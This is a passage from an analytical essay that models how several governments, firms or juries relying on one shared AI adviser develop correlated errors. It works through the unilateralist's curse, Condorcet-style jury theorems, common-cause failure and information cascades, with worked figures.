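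### Common and competing interests

The hiring trap also arises only if the firms have competing interests. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cal, the second firm to adopt the shared ranking gains 0.012 on average, while its rival loses 0.043. If both firms belonged to one owner and cared only about their total, only one of them would adopt the shared ranking, since that gives the highest total.

Whenever all actors receive the same payoff and each gains by switching to a shared adviser regardless of what the others do, every switch raises everyone's payoff. Once all have switched, they are better off than when they started. The theorem's outcome, in which sharing is each firm's best choice but leaves both worse off, therefore can't occur.

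*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) extends the point to voters who want the same thing but have different information. If the group would outperform any individual when everyone votes for what their own information favours, then there is also an equilibrium in which the group does so. The proof uses the fact that when all players share a payoff, the joint plan with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium. If one player could do better by departing from it alone, everyone's payoff would rise above the highest one possible.

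The best shared plan may not be the one that comes naturally. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that it need not be rational for everybody to vote on their own judgment, even if they all want the better option. The same is true of the altruists in the unilateralist's curse. If each acts whenever its own estimate is favourable, any one of them could improve the outcome by being more cautious. The higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues calculated is the best plan for actors who all use the same cutoff.

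These results don't require independent information. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, allow jurors' information to be related in any way, including through a shared adviser. They show that if some fixed voting strategies make the jury almost certain to be right as it grows, some equilibrium does too. But this condition is hard to meet when jurors share an adviser. If five governments know only what one AI system has told them, a sixth that relies on the same system adds no information, and no way of voting can make the group more reliable than the system.

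Governments that want the same thing can still go wrong, either because their information is bad or because they settle on a worse equilibrium than they could have reached. Suppose four governments are going to release the mosquitoes whatever the evidence says. The fifth has no reason to hold back, because its decision makes no difference. If all five reason like this, every government releases and none can improve matters by changing its policy alone, although all of them would prefer to wait for evidence. Communication solves this problem, but it can't supply information that the governments and their adviser lack.

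Real powers are partly rivals, and rivalry can bring the trap back. Suppose each government pays its safety agency according to the importance of the hazard it investigates, even if another country's agency has investigated the same one. An agency then earns 1.43 on average with its own ranking and 1.48 with the shared one, regardless of what the other does. Both agencies adopt the shared ranking, and the value they cover together falls from 2.12 to 1.48. The agencies are slightly better off, so neither has a reason to complain, and the public bears the loss.

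A little concern for the common good would prevent this. The second agency to adopt gains 0.05 for itself but reduces the value covered by 0.66, so it would refuse if it cared about the common result 8% as much as its own reward. In the hiring example, the second firm would refuse only if it gave its rival's losses more than 27% of the weight it gave its own gains. Shared adoption is therefore hardest to prevent when the adviser clearly benefits each actor and each adoption adds only slightly to a common loss.

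Some kinds of competition discourage agencies from sharing a ranking. If two agencies that investigate the same hazard have to split the credit, each earns only 0.74 when both use the shared ranking. Either could earn 1.05 by returning to its own ranking while the other kept the shared one, so they don't both adopt it. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives a formal model in which competitive markets favour a variety of AI models for a similar reason. Raghavan tested the idea with language models playing Scattergories, a word game that rewards only answers that are both correct and unique. He also showed that a model that scores well alone may be of little value once competitors use the same one. Governments could apply this to safety work by rewarding agencies for examining dangers that nobody else has examined.

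Rivalry matters differently when the decision is whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an initiative doesn't depend on who undertakes it. That assumption fits a gene drive that crosses every border, but not a weapon or a technology that gives its first owner an advantage. They describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably already working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set the British bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

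Rotblat's decision depended on what an enemy might do first, and an error about the enemy was enough to reverse it. A shared adviser could cause the same error in several countries at once. If it overstated how close each country's rivals were to some dangerous capability, each government might hurry for seemingly good reasons, and the others would see that haste as confirmation of the adviser's estimate.

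Rivals may also refuse to follow the remedies. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to vote and accept the result. The fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and the paper suggests that the others might fairly exclude it from voting. Exclusion would keep the vote fair and might give the fifth nation a reason to comply, but it wouldn't stop that nation from going ahead.

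### When some choices do harm

Kleinberg and colleagues' bound, under which firms in equilibrium get at least half of the best achievable total, applies only if no candidate has a negative value. This restriction is mild for hiring, since most employees add some value, but it rules out the main case of interest when a choice could lead to catastrophe.

Kleinberg and Raghavan noted that sharing a ranking can turn a positive total into a negative one, and a small change to the hiring example shows how. If each candidate's value is reduced by 1.24, Ana is worth 0.76, Ben −0.24 and Cal −1.24. Both firms behave as before and adopt the shared ranking. Together they lose 0.002, whereas they would have gained 0.003 with private rankings. They would gain the most, 0.029, if only one of them adopted the shared ranking.

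The loss from sharing is still only 0.005, so the change of sign doesn't mean that the damage has grown. But adding or subtracting a constant also shows how little the bound guarantees when stakes are extreme. Suppose that two firms' best arrangement would give them a total of 3, but hiring any of the worst candidates would lose a firm 1,000. Adding 1,000 to every value makes them all non-negative, so the bound applies, and the best total becomes 2,003. The bound guarantees the firms at least half of that in equilibrium, or 1,001.5. After subtracting the 2,000 again, it guarantees only that together they lose no more than 998.5 on average.

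The bound therefore guarantees only that the equilibrium will be at least halfway from the worst possible result to the best achievable one. That is tolerable in hiring, but if the worst result is the collapse of an ecosystem, the halfway point is itself a disaster. The looser bound for biased advice has the same weakness because it also assumes non-negative values. The proof of a modest loss therefore doesn't cover cases where the stakes are this high, and other reasoning has to settle whether sharing an adviser causes large losses in them.

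Governments can refuse to act, an option that firms in the model lack. A refusal is worth zero, so a government that always recognized harmful acts would never do worse than zero. The option to refuse protects governments except when the adviser mistakes a harmful act for a good one.

When governments choose which hazards to investigate, negative values are less of a problem, because investigating the mould wastes time but does no harm. If governments take turns and avoid one another's choices, the bound of 2 applies as it does to firms, but it fails if they choose without coordinating. Suppose ten governments choose among ten equally important hazards, and each cares only about the importance of the hazard it investigates. All ten could follow the same list to the same hazard, and none would gain by switching. They would then cover one tenth of what they could have covered by dividing the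 list.

### One outcome instead of an average

Social welfare in the hiring model is an average over all possible outcomes. An average is informative for a company that hires thousands of people, since its good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but a world that makes an irreversible choice once gets only one of those outcomes. The two systems in the hiring example affect the extreme outcomes differently.

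| People hired | Total value | Private rankings | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| Ana and Cal | 2 | 28.6% | 27.4% |
| Ben and Cal | 1 | 11.6% | 12.4% |

The shared ranking makes both the best and the worst results slightly more likely. With private rankings, one firm can correct the other's mistake or spoil its good choice, so middling results are more common. An employer that hired this way every week might reasonably ignore the difference. It would need about 135,000 rounds of each system to distinguish the 0.005 gap in the averages from chance by two standard errors.

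If the bottom row stood for a catastrophe, its probability would matter far more than the other two. An average can reflect this if it gives the catastrophe a large enough negative value, and an expected value is meaningful even for a choice made once. But a figure such as total value covered may leave out some of the harm. In the hazard example, sharing reduces the averages by 30% but more than doubles the chance that nobody examines the virus, from 18.4% to 39.8%. A government official who looked only at the averages would miss the second change, which matters more if the virus could kill most of humanity.

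The theorem also assumes that firms know how accurate each ranking is. An employer can find out by checking how its past hires performed. A government facing a new kind of organism has few comparable cases, so it may have to take the adviser's accuracy on trust.

Errors about accuracy can do more harm than the trap itself. Suppose the shared ranking in the hiring example has an accuracy of φ = 2.1, but both firms believe the vendor's claim of 2.2. Both adopt it, which they wouldn't have done had they known the truth, and the total falls to 2.454, which is 0.029 below what private rankings would have given them. That shortfall is more than five times as large as when the claim was true. Two firms might discover the mistake after enough disappointing hires, but governments relying on an overrated adviser for a single irreversible decision would have no such chance.

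## Shared error when one, most or all actors must be wrong

Governments that can't check an adviser's accuracy can still decide how many of them must favour an act before it happens, and the effect of a shared mistake depends heavily on that rule. If one government is enough, five that obey the same AI are less likely to release a harmful organism than five with separate advisers (15.9% against 57.8% in the earlier example). If all five must agree, sharing an adviser makes the release far more likely. Real governments would seldom obey or ignore an AI completely, so the calculation must also cover partly shared errors.

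### Errors that overlap in part

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor sees the true value of an act, V\*, plus a random error. To let the errors overlap, split each one into two pieces:

estimate = V\* + √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ε

Z is the same for every actor and might come from an AI system that they all consult. Each actor also has its own ε, which might come from its own experts. Z and each ε follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the spread of each actor's total error constant, so changing ρ changes how strongly the actors' errors are correlated without changing each actor's accuracy.

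The chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead can be derived in three steps. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is at most x, and φ(x) is the height of the curve at x.

1. Suppose the common piece has the value z. An actor holds back if its private piece is too small to push the estimate above zero, which means ε is at most (−V\* − √ρ z)/√(1−ρ). The probability of that is Φ((−V\* − √ρ z)/√(1−ρ)).
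2. With z fixed, only the private pieces still vary, and they are independent. All N actors therefore hold back with that probability raised to the power N.
3. Averaging over the possible values of z and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that somebody acts:

P = 1 − ∫ φ(z) Φ((−V\* − √ρ z)/√(1−ρ))^N dz.

At ρ = 0 this is the formula for independent errors. At ρ = 1 there is no private piece, so the chance is 1 − Φ(−V\*), the same as for one actor.

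In an example with five governments, a harmful release has V\* = −1, and ρ = 0.5. If the common piece of their errors is zero, each government wrongly favours the release 7.9% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 33.6% of the time. If the common piece is two standard deviations too optimistic, each is wrong 72.1% of the time, and at least one is almost certainly wrong. If it is one standard deviation too pessimistic, the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 3.9%. Averaged over all values of the common piece, the chance of a release is 41.4%.

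In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the numerical estimates. Yes-or-no verdicts based on those estimates are less correlated. At ρ = 0.5 and V\* = −1, the correlation between two governments' mistaken verdicts is only 0.28. Measurements of how often two AI systems give the same wrong answer correspond to this verdict correlation, so using them as ρ would understate the overlap.

### What each decision rule does with a shared mistake

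The same split works for other rules. Once z is fixed, the number of governments that favour the release follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance that at least three of the five, or all five, are wrong. The table shows the chance that the harmful release (V\* = −1) goes ahead.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | One is enough | A majority must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
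| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

As overlap increases down the table, the risk falls in the column where one government is enough to cause the release and rises in the other two. Replacing separate advisers with a single shared one makes the release five times as likely under a majority vote, and about 1,600 times as likely if all five governments must agree. In the last row, the voting rule makes no difference because the five governments share one opinion and always vote unanimously.

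When one mistaken government is enough, overlap reduces the risk slowly at first. At ρ = 0.8 the risk is nearly double that of a fully shared estimate, and at ρ = 0.99 it is still 18.8%. The standard deviation of the private error is the square root of its variance, so it is 0.1 even when only 1% of the variance is private. When the common estimate is just below zero, a private error of that size can push the most optimistic of the five governments above it. Governments would have to follow the adviser almost exactly to get most of the benefit.

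Some existing safeguards work by requiring everybody to agree. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising anti-malaria molecule but also flags possible side effects. He argues that the researcher should pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development exist to find side effects and dangers. Patients get the drug only if every stage passes it, which is very safe if the stages make different mistakes. If the same AI system assessed the molecule at each stage, a side effect it couldn't recognize might get through them all.

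In his account of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, the reviewers are less varied. When critics challenged the work, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Several approvals from like-minded reviewers provide less assurance than the same number from reviewers with more varied views, even when no AI is involved.

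### Good acts that nobody takes

A shared adviser can also be wrong about a beneficial act. Suppose the mosquitoes would be safe and would end malaria in a region, with V\* = +1. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the figures are the same as before with the rules swapped.

| Decision rule | Harmful act goes ahead, separate advisers | Harmful act goes ahead, shared adviser | Good act fails, separate advisers | Good act fails, shared adviser |
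|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough | 57.8% | 15.9% | 0.01% | 15.9% |
| A majority must agree | 3.1% | 15.9% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 15.9% | 57.8% | 15.9% |

Sharing an adviser makes it far more likely that nobody takes a good action that any one government could take alone. If all governments must agree, a single pessimist can spoil the action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and Baldr stays in the underworld. A treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it can be spoiled in the same way, and a shared adviser would reduce the number of good treaties that fail.

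Whether sharing an adviser is better depends on how much worse it is to do harm than to miss a benefit. Suppose that harmful and beneficial proposals, with V\* of −1 and +1, are equally common. Under a majority vote, separate advisers are better however the two mistakes are weighted, since they lead to both less often. When one government can act alone, a shared adviser is better if doing harm counts for more than about 0.4 times as much as missing a benefit. When all must agree, separate advisers are better if doing harm counts for more than about 2.6 times as much. An irreversible catastrophe would be far above both thresholds, so for such risks the calculation favours sharing where nobody can stop a lone actor and separate advice where others have a vote or a veto.

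This comparison still assumes that each government acts only on the sign of its estimate, and that the shared adviser's errors are no larger than anyone else's and aren't biased in either direction.

### A biased or more accurate adviser

In a note to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that optimism bias makes wrongful action more likely, even for a lone actor, but set it aside as unrelated to the unilateralist's curse. The bias matters when a group must choose between many unbiased advisers and one that may be biased. If the shared adviser overestimates the value of every act by b on average, its chance of wrongly endorsing an act of value V\* is 1 − Φ(−V\* − b). At V\* = −1, this chance reaches 57.8%, the risk with five separate unbiased advisers, when b is 1.2.

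A bias of 1.2 standard deviations is large, since the adviser would on average judge an act worth −1 to be worth +0.2. But the break-even bias shrinks as the harm grows, from 1.5 for a mild harm (V\* = −0.5) to 0.77 for a severe one (V\* = −2). A shared adviser that is safer than five separate ones when the harm is mild could therefore be more dangerous when it is severe.

Separate advisers may be biased too, especially if their developers made similar choices. If every adviser overestimates by 0.5, then at V\* = −1 the chance of a release is 84.2% with five separate advisers and 30.9% with one shared adviser. So when one government alone can cause a release, bias is a reason against sharing only if the shared adviser is considerably more biased than the separate ones.

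To match a majority vote of five independent voters, a shared adviser has to be more cautious or more accurate than each voter. An adviser of the same accuracy would need a bias of 0.87 standard deviations towards caution to bring the chance of a harmful release down to the vote's 3.1%. It would then reject an act worth +1 about 45% of the time, whereas the vote would reject it only 3.1% of the time. Greater accuracy avoids these extra rejections. An unbiased adviser matches the vote if its errors are about 54% as large as each voter's, which is roughly the accuracy of three or four independent estimates averaged together. To match five independent governments that must all agree, its errors would have to be about 27% as large.

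Bostrom and colleagues also expect majority voting to reduce bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Voters who follow the same adviser don't meet that condition, because they have the same bias.

### Juries that see the same evidence

Philosophers and economists studied overlapping errors in voting long before AI advice existed. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that independence is hard to achieve because votes overlap whenever they have a common cause, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not remove these common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* distinguishes four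 notions of independence and shows that which one applies depends on the network of causes behind people's opinions.

A shared body of evidence is the common cause that most resembles a shared adviser. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) starts with a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and no juror can think of an innocent explanation for it. Adding jurors would not help, because they would all see the same hair.

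In their model, the truth produces the evidence and the evidence produces the votes. For any body of evidence there is a best possible interpretation, the one that an ideal reader who did not know the truth would give. Each juror reaches that interpretation with some probability above one half, independently of the others. If the evidence misleads with probability m, and B is the probability that most jurors interpret it as the ideal reader would, then

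P(majority is right) = (1 − m)·B + m·(1 − B).

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but most jurors misread it and so reach the right verdict. As the jury grows, B approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches 1 − m.

Suppose that an AI system's report on a new organism is misleading one time in ten, and that each government's experts interpret a report correctly 80% of the time. One government is then right 74% of the time and a majority of five is right 85.4% of the time, but a majority of any number of governments is right at most 90% of the time. With independent evidence, five governments that were each right 74% of the time would reach a correct majority 88.6% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right. Dietrich and List (2004) add, in the published version of their paper, that a jury of any size may be unable to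 establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The bell-curve model has a similar limit. At ρ = 0.5, the majority of five wrongly favours the harmful release 10.6% of the time. With very many voters, the private pieces cancel out and the vote is wrong whenever √ρ·Z exceeds 1, which happens 7.9% of the time. This limit is 1.3% at ρ = 0.2 and 13.2% at ρ = 0.8.

This is less hopeful than most earlier work on correlated votes. According to Dietrich and List, those models usually still implied that a large enough majority is almost always right, provided the correlation was not too high, and differed from Condorcet mainly in how quickly the group became that reliable. Bostrom and colleagues rely on one such result, by Krishna Ladha (1992), to claim that a certain level of correlation does not reduce the performance of a majority vote. But results about very large groups are of limited use to five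 governments. In the table above, a correlation of 0.2 doubles the chance of a wrong majority.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) defend a middle position, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a theorist who wants votes to be independent has to hold all their common causes fixed, including the evidence. But the evidence sometimes misleads, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's assumption that voters are competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem assumes only that voters tend to be competent, so that, for instance, they are 60% likely to be right at least as often as they are 40% likely to be right. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither answer).

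Kaniovski (2008) proves that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate only beyond it. For example, suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, any two votes have a correlation of 0.5, and there is no further dependence among the three together. All three are right 43.2% of the time and exactly two are right 14.4% of the time, so the majority is right 57.6% of the time, which is less often than a single voter. In this setting, if p is each voter's accuracy and c the correlation, going from one voter to three changes the group's accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3c), which is negative when p is above one half and c is above one third.

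### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers call the same problem in machinery common-cause failure. A plant may have three backup generators so that two can fail without harm, but one flood can disable all three if they are in the same basement.

A simple way to allow for it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component at once. If each of n components fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

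βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

Suppose the generators are replaced by five safety reviewers who each miss a danger 15.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a common cause, all five miss it about 1.6% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, which does not depend on the number of reviewers, so ten reviewers would do almost no better than five. Halving the common-cause fraction to 5% would roughly halve the risk.

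The bell-curve model gives a similar figure for five reviewers at ρ = 0.5 (1.5%), but each additional reviewer continues to reduce the risk. Although the shared error in that model shifts every reviewer's estimate, a reviewer with a large enough private error in the cautious direction can still catch the danger. In the beta-factor model, a common cause makes all the reviewers fail, however many there are.

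The chance that all reviewers fail depends on more than their accuracy and the correlation between pairs of them. For example, in two groups of five, each reviewer might miss 15.9% of dangers, with a correlation of 0.28 between any two reviewers' misses. If errors in the first group follow the bell-curve model, all five reviewers miss the same danger 1.5% of the time. If errors in the second follow the beta-factor model, the figure is 5.0%. A test that compared reviewers only two at a time could not tell these groups apart. For juries, Kaniovski's method addresses this problem by computing the highest and lowest reliability a group could have, given its members' accuracy and how their votes depend on one another.

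Engineers also have to choose between decision rules. A shutdown system that trips when any one of three sensors raises an alarm will stop the plant too often for no reason, and one that waits for all three may fail to stop it in an emergency. Requiring two out of three is a common compromise, but it gives less protection if all three sensors have the same defect, just as a majority vote gives less protection if all the voters have the same adviser.

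### How cautious each actor should be

The release figures above for the case where one actor is enough assume that each government goes ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues recommend higher thresholds for actors who cannot communicate (0.54 for two actors and 1 for four), but these assume independent errors, so a shared adviser changes the calculation.

To derive the threshold, note that an actor's decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back. An actor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold T should therefore be indifferent, given that everyone else's estimate is below T:

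E(V\* | own estimate = T, all others below T) = 0.

If the errors are independent, the others' restraint is evidence that the act is harmful. An estimate just above zero is too weak to outweigh that evidence, so the threshold T has to be positive. If all actors have the same estimate, the others' restraint adds no information, and the condition for T becomes E(V\* | estimate = T) = 0. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true value V\* has the same variance as the errors, in which case an estimate of T implies an average true value of T/2. That is zero only if T = 0, so a group that shares one estimate should act on it just as a single actor would.

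Partial overlap leads to intermediate thresholds. For two actors, the best threshold falls from 0.54 at ρ = 0 to 0.39 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.18 at ρ = 0.9.

The right degree of caution thus depends on how much the actors' errors overlap, which they may not know. The table shows the average value that four actors achieve per decision under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions. An actor who always knew the true value would average 0.399.

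| Threshold used by all four | Independent estimates | One shared estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best for a shared estimate) | 0.233 | 0.282 |
| 1 (best for independent estimates) | 0.327 | 0.220 |

Using the wrong threshold loses between a fifth and a third of the attainable value. In the table, four actors who naively follow separate estimates do worse than four who share one (0.282), but they do better if they are suitably cautious (0.327), and better still if they can pool their estimates and act on the average (0.357). Sharing an adviser reduces the curse by giving up information, so actors who can adjust for the curse in other ways do better with separate estimates.

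The two possible mistakes about ρ also have different consequences. If four governments wrongly believe they share an estimate, they will use a threshold of 0, and a harmful release at V\* = −1 will happen 49.9% of the time, instead of 8.8% with the right threshold. If they wrongly believe their estimates are independent, they will use a threshold of 1. They will then miss half of the opportunities worth +1, instead of 15.9%, but make a harmful release only 2.3% of the time. If the act is irreversible and any government can take it alone, it is safer to assume too little overlap than too much.

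With vetoes the advice is the reverse. As Armstrong points out, actors who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits. By symmetry, four governments with independent errors should each block only if their own estimate is below −1. They will then let through a harmful act with V\* = −1 only if all four estimates are too optimistic, which happens 6.3% of the time. But if all four consulted the same AI, they let it through 50% of the time. Each government is less cautious because it expects the others to catch its mistakes, but the others make the same error. A group with vetoes should therefore assume that its errors overlap until it has evidence that they don't.

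Mistakes about overlap matter less if actors respond to the curse by randomising whether they act on a favourable impression. In the example from *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, each of fifteen scientists who thinks a discovery safe to publish does so with a probability of about 15%. If all fifteen share one impression, which is right 75% of the time, someone publishes a harmful discovery about 23% of the time and a beneficial one about 68% of the time. If they always published on a favourable impression, the rates would be 25% and 75%. The difference is small because, with fifteen scientists, at least one will usually publish when the impression is favourable.

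### How the curse returns

The unilateralist's curse disappears if all actors make the same estimate, as Bostrom and colleagues say. Consulting the same adviser is not enough to remove it, because actors can still use the advice differently.

Suppose each of five governments averages the AI's estimate with an equally accurate estimate from its own experts. Each government's errors shrink by about 30%, and its chance of wrongly favouring a release at V\* = −1 falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. But the private estimates differ, so the most optimistic government again determines whether a release happens. The chance that at least one of the five releases the mosquitoes is 24.2%, compared with 15.9% if they all followed the AI, even though each government is now more accurate. For a more severe harm (V\* = −2), averaging is better than following the AI, with a 1.0% chance of release against 2.3%, because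 the additional information matters more than the additional disagreement.

Governments may also trust the AI to different degrees. If every government starts out neutral and has no other evidence, these differences do no harm, because the weight given to the AI's estimate doesn't change its sign and all the governments decide alike. Differences matter when a government already has a view of its own. Suppose one government starts out believing that a release is worth +1. It gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and its own starting view a weight of 1 − w, and goes ahead if the weighted sum is above zero, which happens whenever the AI's estimate is above −(1 − w)/w. At V\* = −1 the results are as follows.

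| Weight on the AI's estimate | Lowest AI estimate at which the government acts | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 90% | −0.11 | 18.7% |
| 80% | −0.25 | 22.7% |
| 50% | −1 | 50.0% |
| 25% | −3 | 97.7% |

If the other four governments follow the AI exactly or are more sceptical about the release, these figures do not change. The government that is both enthusiastic about the project and distrustful of the adviser decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to start with different beliefs, and doubt that rational discussion would remove these differences in practice. Armstrong expects disagreement to be greatest for small probabilities of extreme harm. There is little data on such risks, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and they reach very different conclusions. An AI adviser might narrow that disagreement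 if governments trusted it, but it would have no more data about the extreme cases than they do.

Governments that trust the adviser equally may still interpret its report differently, just as two jurors in Dietrich and List's jury model may draw opposite conclusions from the same defendant's smile. Suppose again that the AI's report misleads one time in ten and each government interprets a report correctly 80% of the time. If the organism is dangerous and any one government can release it, the chance that at least one of five concludes that it is safe is 70.5%. With independent evidence and the same individual error rate (26%), the chance would be 77.8%, so sharing a long technical report reduces the unilateralist's curse only slightly. A plain yes or no leaves less room for interpretation, but that also makes each government less likely to notice a mistake.

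One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is also weaker when actors share an adviser. If a vote is impractical, they suggest that each actor imagine one and go ahead only if a majority would probably be in favour. This restrains an optimist who realizes that others would disagree. But a government that knows its peers have received the same favourable answer from the AI will predict a favourable majority, so the imaginary vote will only confirm that answer. They also discuss giving a vote to outsiders who are competent to judge the act or will be affected by it. If the insiders share an adviser, outsiders would improve the result only if they had formed their opinions without it.

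Finally, a government that wants to go ahead with a release may be able to consult one AI system after another until one approves. If M systems have independent errors and the accuracy assumed above, the chance that at least one wrongly approves a release at V\* = −1 is 1 − 0.841^M. With five systems it is 57.8%, the same as for five governments deciding separately. If the systems' errors are correlated, with ρ = 0.8, the chance is 30.5%, still almost twice that of a government that asks only once. Asking a single system repeatedly in different words could have a similar effect if its answers vary.

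A government that weighed all the answers would not make this mistake. If each system is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, four refusals and one approval give odds of 27 to 1 against the release. The danger comes from counting only the approval. Governments could reduce it by naming their adviser before they ask, or by publishing every answer they receive.

Even a rule that all must agree can fail if the actors consult AI systems selectively. Suppose five governments each have a veto, all want to go ahead, and each searches the same five AI systems for one that approves. One mistaken system is then enough to satisfy every government. The chance of a harmful release is 57.8%, compared with 0.01% if each government had consulted a different system and accepted its answer.

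## What agreement is worth as evidence, and how shared advice affects learning

A government that approves an act also gives other governments a reason to approve it. An official who learns that four other countries have judged the mosquitoes safe will become more confident, and rightly if the four reached that view separately. But if all four asked the same AI system that the official's government uses, their approvals add almost nothing to what the official already knew.

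### The effective number of opinions

How much a group's agreement is worth depends on how many independent opinions it contains. Suppose n actors estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The effective number of independent opinions follows in three steps:

1. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The first term comes from the actors taken singly and the second from the overlap between pairs.
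2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
3. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If twenty actors' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the effective number of independent opinions, m, is 20/12.4, or about 1.6. Their average is hardly more reliable than one opinion, and adding more actors barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

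| Number of actors | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The formula also works for groups with unequal ties if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. If twenty governments split evenly between two independent AI systems and follow them exactly, they count as two independent opinions. If nineteen follow one system and the twentieth relies on its own experts, a plain average of the twenty is worth only 1.1 independent opinions. An observer who knew this could give the twentieth government half the total weight, which would make the average worth two.

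### Counting echoes as confirmations

Bayes' rule shows how far an observer can go wrong by missing the overlap. Suppose an official in a sixth country initially sees a 10% chance that the mosquitoes are safe, or odds of 1 to 9. Each of five governments approves a safe organism 80% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. One approval multiplies the odds of safety by 0.8/0.2 = 4, raising them to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

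Five independent approvals multiply the odds that the organism is safe by 4⁵ = 1,024, raising the probability of safety to 99.1%. If the five governments repeated one AI's answer, their approvals together multiply the odds by only 4. An official who treats the repeated approvals as independent will therefore be almost certain that the organism is safe when it is probably dangerous.

If the official does not know whether the governments shared an adviser, the chance of five approvals is a weighted average of the chances with and without a shared adviser. Even a slight suspicion of a common source greatly weakens the evidence.

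| Chance that all five repeat one AI | Five approvals multiply the odds of safety by | Resulting probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 143 | 94.1% |
| 10% | 18 | 67.2% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 38.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 30.8% |

A split vote can be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. If four governments approve and one objects, they can't all be repeating the same answer, so the official can treat them as independent. The objection cancels one approval, and the remaining three raise the odds of safety by a factor of 4³ = 64. This is stronger evidence of safety than five approvals if the official thinks the probability of a common source is above about 2.5%. The comparison assumes that governments either follow the AI exactly or ignore it. If they mix its answer with their own judgments, a split doesn't rule out a shared source.

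### Crowds that have all seen the same prediction

Recent models of information cascades add a shared AI signal to the problem of the investors who decide in turn. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies people who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees both the AI's prediction and what earlier people concluded.

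If the AI is at least as accurate as a private impression, the first person follows its advice regardless of her own impression. Her judgment therefore tells the second person nothing new, so he follows the AI too. Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. After twenty people have agreed, an observer who treats each judgment as an independent impression would put the odds that they are right at about 23 million to one. The correct odds are those of the AI alone, 17 to 3. Lu and colleagues prove that the naive observer's overconfidence grows in proportion to the size of the crowd, while the evidence a careful observer draws from the crowd stays bounded.

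A crowd can correct a less accurate AI. Let x be the chance that the crowd ends up following the AI when the AI is right, and let q be the accuracy of a private impression. With probability q, the first person's impression matches the AI, and everyone afterwards agrees with the AI. If it doesn't match, the second person's impression either matches, which returns the crowd to where it began, or doesn't, which starts a cascade against the AI. So x = q + (1 − q)qx, which gives x = q/(1 − q + q²).

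At q = 0.7, the crowd keeps a correct AI prediction 88.6% of the time and overturns a wrong one 62% of the time. With the stronger AI, it keeps every correct prediction and overturns no wrong ones. If both kinds of error count equally, people do better to let the AI decide only if it is right more than 84.5% of the time. If accepting a wrong prediction is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the AI has to be right more than 98.2% of the time.

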